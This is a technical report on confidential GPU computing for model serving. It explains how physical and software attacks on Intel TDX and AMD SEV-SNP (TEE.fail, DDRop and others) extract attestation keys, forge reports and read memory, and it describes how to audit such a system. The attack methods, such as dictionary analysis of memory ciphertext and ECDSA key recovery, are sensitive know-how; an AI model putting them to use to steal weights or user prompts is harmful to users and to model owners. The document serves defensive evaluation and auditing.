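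The tests on eight-GPU servers are a poor guide to the racks. In the racks, the Grace and Vera CPUs connect to their GPUs over a form of NVLink, so progress on PCIe encryption for Intel and AMD servers may matter little. It matters more for the two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 CPUs that NVIDIA added in October. On a rack, as on the B300, someone has to program the switches. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single protected domain, but the model developer should ask who runs the switch software and whether the attestation evidence includes the routes. With Confidential Bare Metal, where the developer manages the software on a dedicated server, it should also ask whether it can run the Fabric Manager itself.

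## Judging attacks on the CPU side that undo the GPU's protection

An attacker who can read the CVM's memory doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the GPU, because that memory holds the users' prompts in plaintext and the master secret from which all the session keys are derived.

Someone who can forge the CPU's attestation report doesn't have to read that memory. The company relies on the report to decide where to send its weights, so a forged one can lead it to send them to an unprotected machine. Since 2025, researchers have both read the memory and forged reports on up-to-date servers, using devices that cost less than $1,000 and attach to the memory bus, the wires between the CPU and its memory modules.

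### Why encrypted memory can still leak

A CPU that runs CVMs encrypts their data as it leaves the chip. Intel (2026) says its CPUs use AES-XTS, which mixes the data's physical address into the encryption, so the same value produces different ciphertexts at different addresses. But the encryption is deterministic. Nothing in the calculation changes with time, so writing the same value twice to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext.

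Suppose the company's software stores a setting that is either 0 or 1. With invented and shortened ciphertexts, the bus might carry this:

| Moment | Address | Value | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 3F9C |
| 2 | A | 1 | B204 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 3F9C |
| 4 | B | 0 | 71AE |

Someone recording the bus doesn't need a key to see that the value at A changed and then changed back. If they learn what A held at moment 1, perhaps because they sent the request that set it, they can recognize that value whenever it returns to A. Over time, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values.

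A dictionary works only for data with few possible values, because AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time and a match requires the whole block to repeat. Sixteen characters of a user's prompt will seldom recur at one address, so the method is poorly suited to reading prompts. It works much better for stealing cryptographic keys, because the programs that use them often look up values in small tables.

On PCIe, NVIDIA avoids the problem by using a new initialization vector for each message. Doing something similar for memory would require tracking a changing value for every piece of it. Intel's older SGX processors for PCs didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Intel switched to deterministic encryption so that its server CPUs could protect up to 1 TB.

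### How TEE.fail extracted Intel's attestation keys

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue first used the dictionary method in an attack called WireTap, against SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, wrote on 22 October that WireTap and a similar attack did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to Intel TDX. Six days later, the WireTap team announced TEE.fail, which worked on both.

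Earlier researchers had put the cost of recording a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyzer (an instrument that records electrical signals). Their interposer could record only one memory channel, and a server needs at least 16 before it can run TDX. So they worked out which addresses belonged to that channel and changed the host's operating system to put the data they wanted at those addresses. They also repeatedly flushed the CPU's caches to force the data onto the bus. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine.

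They targeted an Intel program that runs in an SGX enclave and holds a key that Intel has certified for that CPU. All TDX and SGX attestation on the machine depends on this key. To sign a message with it, the program picks a secret number *k* and uses it only once. To save time, the program prepares a table of values, splits *k* into groups of a few bits, and looks up one entry for each group. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matched each lookup against them to recover *k* piece by piece.

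For this type of signature, ECDSA, knowing *k* is enough. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is the hash of the message, *d* the private key and *n* a public constant, then

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n, and so d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

The attacker knows everything on the right except *k*, so a single signing operation gives away the private key.

The CPU the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to a machine with all its security patches, so a verifier had no reason to distrust the key. They could use the key on any computer to sign a report describing any software they liked. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6.

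AMD's Zen 5 server CPUs have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's ciphertext. It doesn't cover the bus, where the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran inside a CVM. Those keys belonged to a program, not to AMD's attestation system, but the company's TLS key is the same kind of key. Someone who has it can pose as the company's server, and the relay attack on attested TLS requires such a key.

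### How unprotected work passed NVIDIA's checks

Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences for GPUs on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. They ran two applications without any TEE protection, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

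The CPU-side attacks compromise the CPU's evidence. A hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's quote normally ties the two together, but it proves nothing if the attacker can write and sign the quote. The attacks did not read a confidential GPU's memory, extract a key from a GPU or forge NVIDIA's signature. The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes NVIDIA's protection as defeated, which is right about the result but could mislead a buyer about the cause.

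A dishonest provider could use this against the company in the example. If the provider submitted a forged CPU quote with the borrowed GPU report, every check would pass, and the company's key service would release the key to the weights.

An attacker can also steal the key from a CPU outside the provider's building, because a key taken from one CPU can sign reports for machines anywhere until Intel revokes it. An administrator who never physically accesses the company's server could therefore use a key that someone else extracted.

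### How DDRop makes the CPU read old data

TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM, a $50 device for DDR4 servers, had already shown that an interposer can also interfere with that traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), it does not interfere while the server starts, but later redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. Intel's firmware checks for overlapping addresses before it enables confidential computing, when the device has not yet begun redirecting them. On AMD, according to Keysight, the researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting a modified one. AMD's security processor then attested the modified machine as genuine.

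DDR5's different command format makes this redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented another method. A device corrupts a write command on its way to the memory module, so the module discards it. The device then blocks the error signal, so the CPU continues as if the write had succeeded while the old data stays in memory.

The old data still decrypts correctly, so encryption doesn't reveal the problem. The memory lacks freshness, a guarantee that each read returns the latest value written. If the CVM withdraws a user's access by changing a 1 to a 0 and the device drops that write, the next read returns 1 and the user still has access. On PCIe, the message counters would catch a stale message, but the CPU keeps no such counters for memory.

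The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The attacker must control the host's operating system, hypervisor and BIOS, and needs one short visit to fit the device, after which the attack runs entirely in software. DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, while TEE.fail had to slow the bus down, which an alert customer might have noticed. It works against Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

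The most serious results concern TDX, where only trusted firmware called the TDX module may write a CVM's page tables. The module fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps the data the attacker had left there, which decrypts into entries of the attacker's choice. The attacker does this to their own CVM, which can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways.

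To read a victim's memory, the attackers overwrote the encrypted settings of its CVM, which include a debug mode flag. They couldn't choose the decrypted values without the victim's key, but each overwrite had a 50% chance of turning the flag on, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The hypervisor then copied out the victim's memory in plaintext and restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changed.

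To fake a trusted machine, the attackers changed the launch measurement of their own CVM to that of a legitimate one. When this CVM requested a report, the TDX module signed the false measurement with a genuine key. A company that checked the report would see the measurement of its own approved software, even though the CVM might contain a back door.

TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that would stop the debug attack but not the forged measurement. The CPU stores a 28-bit check value with each small piece of memory, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. According to Intel's technical paper, the CPU computes this value from the ciphertext, a number derived from the address, some status bits and a key. These inputs don't include a counter, so an old piece of memory still matches its old check value. And when attackers alter the records of their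 own CVM, the CPU computes new check values for the altered records under the right key. The mode is still worth requesting, though it leaves less room for correcting memory errors.

Neither demonstration involved a GPU, but the forged measurement could get past a check that catches borrowed GPU reports. The provider could attach a real GPU in confidential mode to a CVM with a back door. The GPU's report would then come from the right machine, and its hash in the CPU's quote would be correct. The driver in that CVM would have genuine session keys and could send them to the provider.

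### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks on CVMs require no device. *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) voids SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees by overwriting eight bytes of the table in which AMD's CPUs record who owns each page of memory, while the security processor is still setting up that table. *Mior* (2026) diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so that critical protections never start and the hypervisor can read a CVM's memory or forge its reports. *SKYFALL* recovers leftover CVM data from the cache of AMD processors. In August, Intel (2026) rated a set of flaws in its TDX module as high severity. Manufacturers can usually repair such flaws. Intel released firmware updates with its advisory, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for a related flaw in Zen 5. Manufacturers are less willing to deal with side channels.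 TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX machine uses, and AMD's *TDXRay* classes the attack's techniques as known and out of scope. Google also left leaks of memory access patterns out of its security review of TDX 1.5. When a flaw is patched, the company's verifier should reject any CPU with firmware that predates the patch.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel wrote that TEE.fail "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such attacks. AMD similarly states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

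In an NVIDIA white paper from August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that "interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak". Two months later, TEE.fail extracted keys from DDR memory. Intel and AMD, whose encryption protects DDR memory, had never accepted this goal. NVIDIA designed the encryption on PCIe, and none of these attacks breaks it. A buyer should therefore treat NVIDIA's statement as applying only to PCIe.

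The CPU makers have a reasonable engineering case. They built these features for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep strangers away from the machines, and protecting a terabyte of memory against replay is much harder than protecting 512 MB. They also can't do much for servers already in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption. But AMD doesn't apply its rule rigidly. In December 2025 it released fixes for a different physical attack, which it also places outside the threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. So it is worth asking about a fix even when the manufacturer calls an attack out of scope.

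The exclusion is a problem because the customer wanted protection from the provider. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. If the provider also has to guard the memory bus, the customer must trust the provider again. How much this matters depends on who the provider is.

In a large cloud, the people who can change the hypervisor usually can't open a server, and the provider logs visits to its racks. An attack would need one person with both kinds of access, or two people willing to conspire. Confidential computing still stops a lone administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host's software, and those are the likelier threats. The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks is therefore tolerable here for most customers. It is less tolerable for a company that fears a government,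 since De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access, along with insiders and tampering during delivery, among the ways to fit a device. A provider under a court order could supply both software and physical access.

At a small operator, one engineer may have both the root password and the key to the server room. That person could easily buy $159 in parts and spend a few minutes at the server, perhaps with nobody else around to notice. The attestation report would look the same as one from a large cloud. The company's protection then depends on the operator's honesty, backed by a contract.

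If the operator is the adversary, the exclusion removes most of the protection the customer is paying for. Many blockchain projects face this problem because they let anyone join with a server at any location as long as it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked two of them besides dstack. A company that sends its weights to such a server should assume a determined operator can get them.

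### What a customer can still do

Which measures help depends on where the attack happens. A company may face reports forged with a key stolen elsewhere, or an attack from a device on the server it rents.

| Measure | Key stolen from another CPU | Device on the company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Running on trusted premises | Helps only with a list of accepted CPUs | Prevents it, if nobody tampered with the hardware earlier |
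| Accepting only listed CPUs | Blocks the forged reports | No help |
| Requiring proof of location | Blocks them, if whoever vouches for the location is honest | No help against the operator |
| Changing keys often | No help | Reduces what one theft exposes |
| Giving each machine separate secrets | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss |

Keeping the servers on trusted premises gives the strongest protection. The company could own the building, or rent a locked cage and have its own staff open the servers. It should inspect the memory modules before first starting the servers, because an interposer, which sits between a module and the motherboard, could already be there on delivery. Using trusted premises gives up much of the convenience of renting, so it makes most sense for protecting the weights of a new and valuable model.

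Keeping a list of accepted CPUs is an easier way to deal with stolen keys. Intel certifies a separate key for each CPU, so the company's key service can refuse any quote from a processor that isn't on its list, even if the signature is valid. Chuang and colleagues recommend this and report that several blockchain projects are introducing it, along with proof of location as described in *Proof of Cloud*. Both measures need someone other than the provider to confirm that the CPUs are in a secure place.

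The company can also limit how much a single theft reveals by restarting the CVM more often. Suppose a server handles 1,000 prompts an hour and a hostile host records all of its PCIe traffic. A stolen master secret could expose up to 168,000 prompts if the CVM restarts weekly, but at most 24,000 if it restarts daily. However, an attacker whose device stays on the bus can steal the next secret too, and changing keys won't protect weights that someone has already copied.

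Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts private with SGX, had no such limits. Its machines all shared one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the contracts of the whole network. They didn't need to forge any attestation. The company should therefore encrypt stored conversations under different keys for different servers, and let each server decrypt only the conversations of its own users.

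Weights are harder to divide, because a server needs the whole model to answer a prompt on its own. Splitting the model between two operators would leave each with only part of it, but their servers would have to exchange activations over an ordinary network, which is slow. Most companies will find it more practical to run their best model in facilities they trust and offer an older one on rented servers.

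## Carrying out an audit

Who carries out an audit of a confidential GPU affects what the audit can establish, because many of the tests that would expose a leak need access to both the host and the CVM. A customer who rents a server rarely has both.

### Three auditors with different access

A tenant, like the company in the example, works inside the CVM. It can check attestation evidence, change and recompile the open-source drivers, record what its own software does, and search the memory pages it shares with the host. But it can't confirm that the host has no access to the other pages, and it can't act as the attacker by probing the GPU's registers or altering messages in a queue.

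A researcher who also controls the host can do those things, but the results apply to the researcher's own server and don't show how a cloud provider has configured its servers. Such researchers also tend to run small test programs, so they miss flaws in a particular company's serving software.

When a company hires a security firm, the firm gets the source code and design documents and can question staff. It can find flaws that an outsider would probably never trigger, such as a settings file that the software loads after the CPU has measured everything else. But the client sets the scope and deadline, and it can't hand over code it doesn't have, which usually includes NVIDIA's firmware.

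The users in the example have none of this access. They can check the attestation evidence and read whatever the auditors publish.

### Observing closed software from outside

Gu and colleagues' slides show which parts of NVIDIA's software are open and which are closed. CUDA and the firmware on the GPU's controllers are closed, but both interact with open software. CUDA gets its keys from an open driver and calls OpenSSL, and the firmware responds to the open driver's requests. An auditor can record these interactions and infer from them what the closed parts do.

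To study the kernel drivers, Gu and colleagues added code that logged each step. They traced memory wiping by recording every call to the functions that sign commands for SEC2, then working backwards to find what had triggered each call. To study memory faults, they wrote a CUDA program that deliberately caused them. A company that tries this should use a separate test CVM and invented prompts, because the altered driver could write secrets to its log.

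Closed programs need a different method, called preloading. When a Linux program starts, it looks up the shared libraries it needs. A setting called LD_PRELOAD makes the system load another library first, and functions in that library replace any with the same names. An auditor can use this to put a modified encryption library between CUDA and OpenSSL:

1. CUDA calls what it takes to be OpenSSL's encryption function.
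2. The auditor's function runs instead and records the key, the initialization vector (IV) and the length of the data.
3. It passes the call on to the real OpenSSL, so the program continues normally.
4. The auditor compares the recorded key with the session keys in the kernel driver's log to see which GPU unit it belongs to.

An auditor can also use preloading to check whether CUDA ever reuses an IV with the same key, without needing CUDA's source code. However, the log contains only calls to OpenSSL, so anything CUDA encrypted with its own code or sent unencrypted would not appear in it.

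Reading the CVM's memory from the host can help fill that gap. QEMU, the program that ran the CVMs in Gu and colleagues' tests, has a command that prints a virtual machine's memory. The auditor takes an address from the driver's log, reads that page from the host, and compares the result with what the CVM sees. A private page should look like random data to the host, while a shared page looks the same to both, so any secret on it must already be encrypted. Gu and colleagues found the readable RPC headers this way.

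They also compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more detail than its white papers. Patents are weak evidence on their own because lawyers write them to cover many possible designs. A patent can suggest what a controller does, but can't prove that the chip on sale works that way. Some of the resulting uncertainty doesn't affect security. For example, either of two controllers might switch on confidential mode, but both are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

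### The test machine and how long its results last

Gu and colleagues used a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 CPUs, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Their setup didn't support confidential mode on several GPUs at once, so they gave each of their two CVMs one GPU. One CVM ran driver version 550.54.15 with CUDA 12.4, and the other ran 570.86.15 with CUDA 12.8. Their experiments therefore don't cover Intel TDX, NVLink or Blackwell.

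Results from one driver version may not hold for the next, because the GSP's firmware comes with the driver and an update can change the code at both ends of a channel. A new GPU generation can change more. Gu and colleagues read the driver as showing that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, while the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a sequence that the FSP handles without SEC2. An auditor who assumed the wrong sequence would monitor the wrong controller.

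NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists which combinations of GPU, card firmware, driver and confidential mode the company supports. It also warns that once an eight-GPU Hopper server has firmware 1.8.0 or later, its host can't reinstall version 1.7.1 or earlier. An auditor who wants to compare old and new firmware therefore needs a second server that still runs the old version.

The company should record the exact versions with every result and repeat the tests after each update. Most of them can run automatically.

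### Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have a language model summarize their messages, which end-to-end encryption otherwise hides from Meta. The models run on H100s attached to CVMs that use AMD SEV-SNP. In the example's terms, Meta is both the company and the provider. It owns the servers, so the system has to keep out Meta's own engineers.

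The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system in February 2025, before its launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe 12 engineer-weeks of work with full access to the source code and to deployed machines. They ran Meta's CVMs under hypervisors they had modified, and sent large amounts of automatically generated input to the interfaces between host and CVM. They reported 28 findings:

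| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

One of the high-severity findings was that Meta's software switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked the GPU's attestation. An insider could have installed a device that posed as a confidential GPU, copied the users' messages, and passed them to a real GPU with its protection off. Meta's CVMs now check the GPUs and the NVLink switches before the service starts. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026), a CVM shuts down if the check fails. The CVM also accepts only the GPU and switch firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres.

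Other serious flaws were in the software around the GPU. The CVM loaded a settings file after the CPU had measured the system, so an insider could have added LD_PRELOAD to the file without invalidating the attestation evidence. LD_PRELOAD, which an auditor can use to record CUDA's keys, would then have let the insider load a program that copied every message. The host could also supply false tables describing the server's hardware, which would give an imaginary device access to the CVM's memory. Meta fixed both flaws.

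The two partly resolved high-severity findings are harder to fix. First, a phone can't verify that a valid AMD processor is in Meta's data centre rather than an attacker's laboratory. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each processor's certificate, but outsiders can't check where the processors are. Second, researchers can't build an identical copy of Meta's CVM image from public source code, so they can't be sure that the code they read is the code that runs.

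A finding marked "resolved" is resolved only for the problem that the auditors described. For example, they found that an attacker who had stolen a CVM's TLS key could reuse its old attestation report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the user's TLS connection in each report. This stops the reuse of old reports, but an attacker with a stolen key can still forward new ones. Sardar and colleagues later defeated this binding, among others, with their relay attack.

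A buyer should also read past the summary of an audit. The report by Hess and colleagues lists a finding about the fingerprints of private files as resolved in its opening pages but as unresolved in the detailed review at the end.

The security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the same service in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists three medium-risk, 14 low-risk and four informational findings. Meta fixed 16 of the 21, including all three medium-risk ones. One of those three flaws let the host attach network interfaces to the CVM, through which messages might have leaked.

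The two firms' severity ratings aren't comparable. Both firms found that WhatsApp didn't check the CPU's security patch level against AMD's certificate. Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits rated this high and noted separately that it would be difficult to exploit. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC rated it low, using a score that combines severity and difficulty. The teams also found different flaws, so a single audit probably misses some. NCC reported nothing about missing GPU attestation, perhaps because Meta had already begun to fix it, and Trail of Bits reported nothing about network interfaces.

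*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the basic idea of a TEE. That is true of what Trail of Bits examined, but neither firm reviewed NVIDIA's firmware, so neither could have found a flaw there. The audits are good evidence that the software around a confidential GPU needs checking, but they don't show that the GPU itself is sound.

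### An audit of the company's service

Suppose the company hires an auditor, gives them its source code, and provides a test server of the same type as the rented one, with full control of the host. The audit might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Expected result | Sign of failure | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential mode is on and developer mode is off | Query each GPU and compare the answer with the verifier's | The two agree for every GPU | Any GPU in another mode | The provider may configure the rented server differently |
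| The GPU is genuine | Run the certificate, nonce and measurement checks, then submit an old report | The verifier accepts only the new report | It accepts the old one, or treats an error as success | Approved firmware may have a flaw |
| Only the published software runs | Rebuild the CVM image and compare hashes, then alter each file it loads | The hashes match, and every altered file changes the hash or stops the start-up | The service starts with an altered file and the same hash | Someone may have forged the CPU's evidence |
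| The host can't read GPU memory | Scan the registers and try the memory windows from the host | Nearly all reads return zero | Memory contents or many more readable registers | Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most readable registers do |
| Prompts and weights cross PCIe encrypted | Search shared memory for a known prompt and known weights | No match | Any match | The data may cross in a form that the search missed |
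| No IV repeats | Log every key and IV that CUDA passes to OpenSSL | Every pair is different | A pair appears with two messages | CUDA may also encrypt data without OpenSSL |
| Message headers don't reveal users' activity | Read the RPC queues from the host during requests | The counters don't follow the requests | The sequence number rises with each token | Other headers may reveal more |
| Timing doesn't reveal the length of an answer | Time messages for answers of known length | Guesses are no better than chance | Accurate guesses | A better attack may exist |
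| Logs contain no user data | Send marked prompts, some of which cause errors, and search everything that leaves the CVM | No marks | A mark in a log or crash report | A rare error may behave differently |
| Old versions can't receive prompts | Offer users' software an expired image and outdated firmware | It refuses to connect | It connects | The current version may have an undiscovered flaw |

The company should expect some tests to fail. With the driver versions that Gu and colleagues tested, RPC headers are readable, and the timing test will probably fail unless the company pads its answers. The company must then decide whether to accept those leaks.

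For the first row, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a useful starting point. It lists the server, CPU, firmware and GPU settings and who must supply the evidence for each. The auditor should still take the values from the machine itself. The template labels the AMD EPYC 9555 as "Genoa", but that processor is from the next generation, which has different known attacks and fixes.

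Several rows include a negative test, in which the auditor breaks something on purpose to check whether the system detects it. Hess and colleagues altered a file that Meta's CVM was supposed to compare with a public record. The comparison failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway, a flaw that a test with only correct files would not have revealed.

An auditor should check logging carefully because logs are meant to carry information out of the CVM. Meta allows a text log message to leave only if it matches an approved pattern, and the patterns are part of the measured software. But until the CVM has created its TLS key, all logs can leave unfiltered. This is safe only if the CVM contains no secrets before then, so an auditor of a similar system should check the order of events. Meta also exports an application's numerical counters unfiltered, on the grounds that they contain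 no user data. The auditor should check these too, because a frequently updated count of generated tokens would reveal the length of each answer to the host.

An update policy has to retire old software without hiding new versions. WhatsApp rejects a CVM image whose public record is more than three weeks old, which prevents an insider from bringing back a version with a known flaw. The CVM makes similar checks itself, which require a clock that the host can't set back. Meta uses a protected timer in the CPU, set from an authenticated time service.

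Urgent fixes can conflict with openness. If a supplier tells Meta about a flaw in confidence, Meta installs the fix as soon as it can but may not publish it for 90 days or more. During that time, users rely on code that outside researchers can't inspect. Hess and colleagues recommend a fixed deadline for releasing a new image after it enters the public record. They suggest that if Meta can't meet the deadline, an independent reviewer should examine the changes and publish a verdict. The company in the example could write the same rule into its own policy.

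### Searching shared memory for a known prompt

The search for a known prompt is easy to get wrong. The GPU receives the prompt as token numbers and not as text, so searching for the words would find nothing even if the transfer had no encryption at all. A better test goes like this:

1. The auditor writes a prompt of random words, runs it through the model's tokenizer, and records the resulting numbers.
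2. A small program in the CVM deliberately writes a different marker, unencrypted, to a shared page. The auditor searches for it from the host. If the search can't find this marker, it wouldn't find a real leak either.
3. The auditor sends the prompt many times, pauses the CVM at different moments, and copies all its shared pages.
4. The auditor searches the copies for the token numbers in both four-byte and eight-byte form, since serving programs use both, and for the original text.
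5. The auditor repeats the search for the tokens of the answer and, while the model loads, for a short stretch of the weights.

A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, eight random tokens can form about 7 × 10⁴⁰ sequences, while 64 GB of memory has only about 7 × 10¹⁰ places where one could begin.

The location of the match helps identify the fault. Token numbers in the staging buffer would mean the GPU transfer wasn't encrypted. A match on the original text would more likely come from the disk or network software, which also uses shared memory.

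This test can't detect every leak of a prompt. Hess and colleagues point out that Meta's tokenizer reads different parts of a table depending on the text. A host that tracks which parts of memory the CPU uses might be able to work out the tokens without reading the memory's contents. The auditors didn't attempt the attack, but they suggest converting the text into tokens on the user's phone instead of on the server. Meta has left the finding unresolved.

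### What an outside audit can't reach

The firmware on the GSP, SEC2 and the FSP is closed. An auditor can send a controller a message with a false signature and see whether it rejects it, but can't rule out that some other message would get through. Similarly, a scan can show which registers the host can read, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of them do.

CUDA is more accessible because it runs on the CPU, inside the CVM. An auditor can record its calls. They could also try to reverse-engineer the compiled program, but that would take a lot of work, and NVIDIA could change the details in the next release.

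Outsiders have tested some of NVIDIA's cryptography. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the H100 is validated under FIPS 140, a US government standard for encryption products. Laboratories test such products to confirm, for example, that approved algorithms give correct results. But encryption protects only the data that NVIDIA's software passes to it, so a buyer can't tell from the validation whether CUDA encrypts the arguments of every GPU program.

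### Whether NVIDIA should publish more

NVIDIA has some reasons to keep these details private. Competitors could learn from its firmware, and documentation could help attackers. Documenting internal designs would also make them harder to change between generations, because customers would come to depend on them.

The last reason is the weakest, because anyone with an H100 can scan its registers, and Gu and colleagues took the driver's command codes from a development kit that NVIDIA distributes. A government that wants a model's weights can do the same work. Secrecy hinders customers and small research teams more than it hinders such a government, since they have to repeat their experiments whenever NVIDIA changes something.

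NVIDIA could answer many of the open questions without releasing its firmware or telling competitors much. A list of the registers that stay readable in confidential mode, with the purpose of each, would show whether any of them reveal a customer's activity. A description of how CUDA uses its session keys would let auditors test whether CUDA behaves as intended.

NVIDIA could show the firmware's source code to an independent team and let the team publish its findings. CPU makers have allowed similar reviews. Google's researchers published security reviews of AMD's security processor in 2022 and of Intel TDX in 2023. This would be better than no outside review, though customers would have to trust the reviewers, and the findings would apply only to the versions reviewed.

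Hess and colleagues also suggest a public log of NVIDIA's certificates and of the reference values for its firmware. Today, NVIDIA could sign special firmware for a single customer's GPUs, perhaps under a court order, and that customer's verifier would accept it. If verifiers accepted only values from the log, NVIDIA would have to list the special firmware where anyone could notice it. The log would not need to contain source code, and a company buying thousands of GPUs could ask for such a log in its contract.
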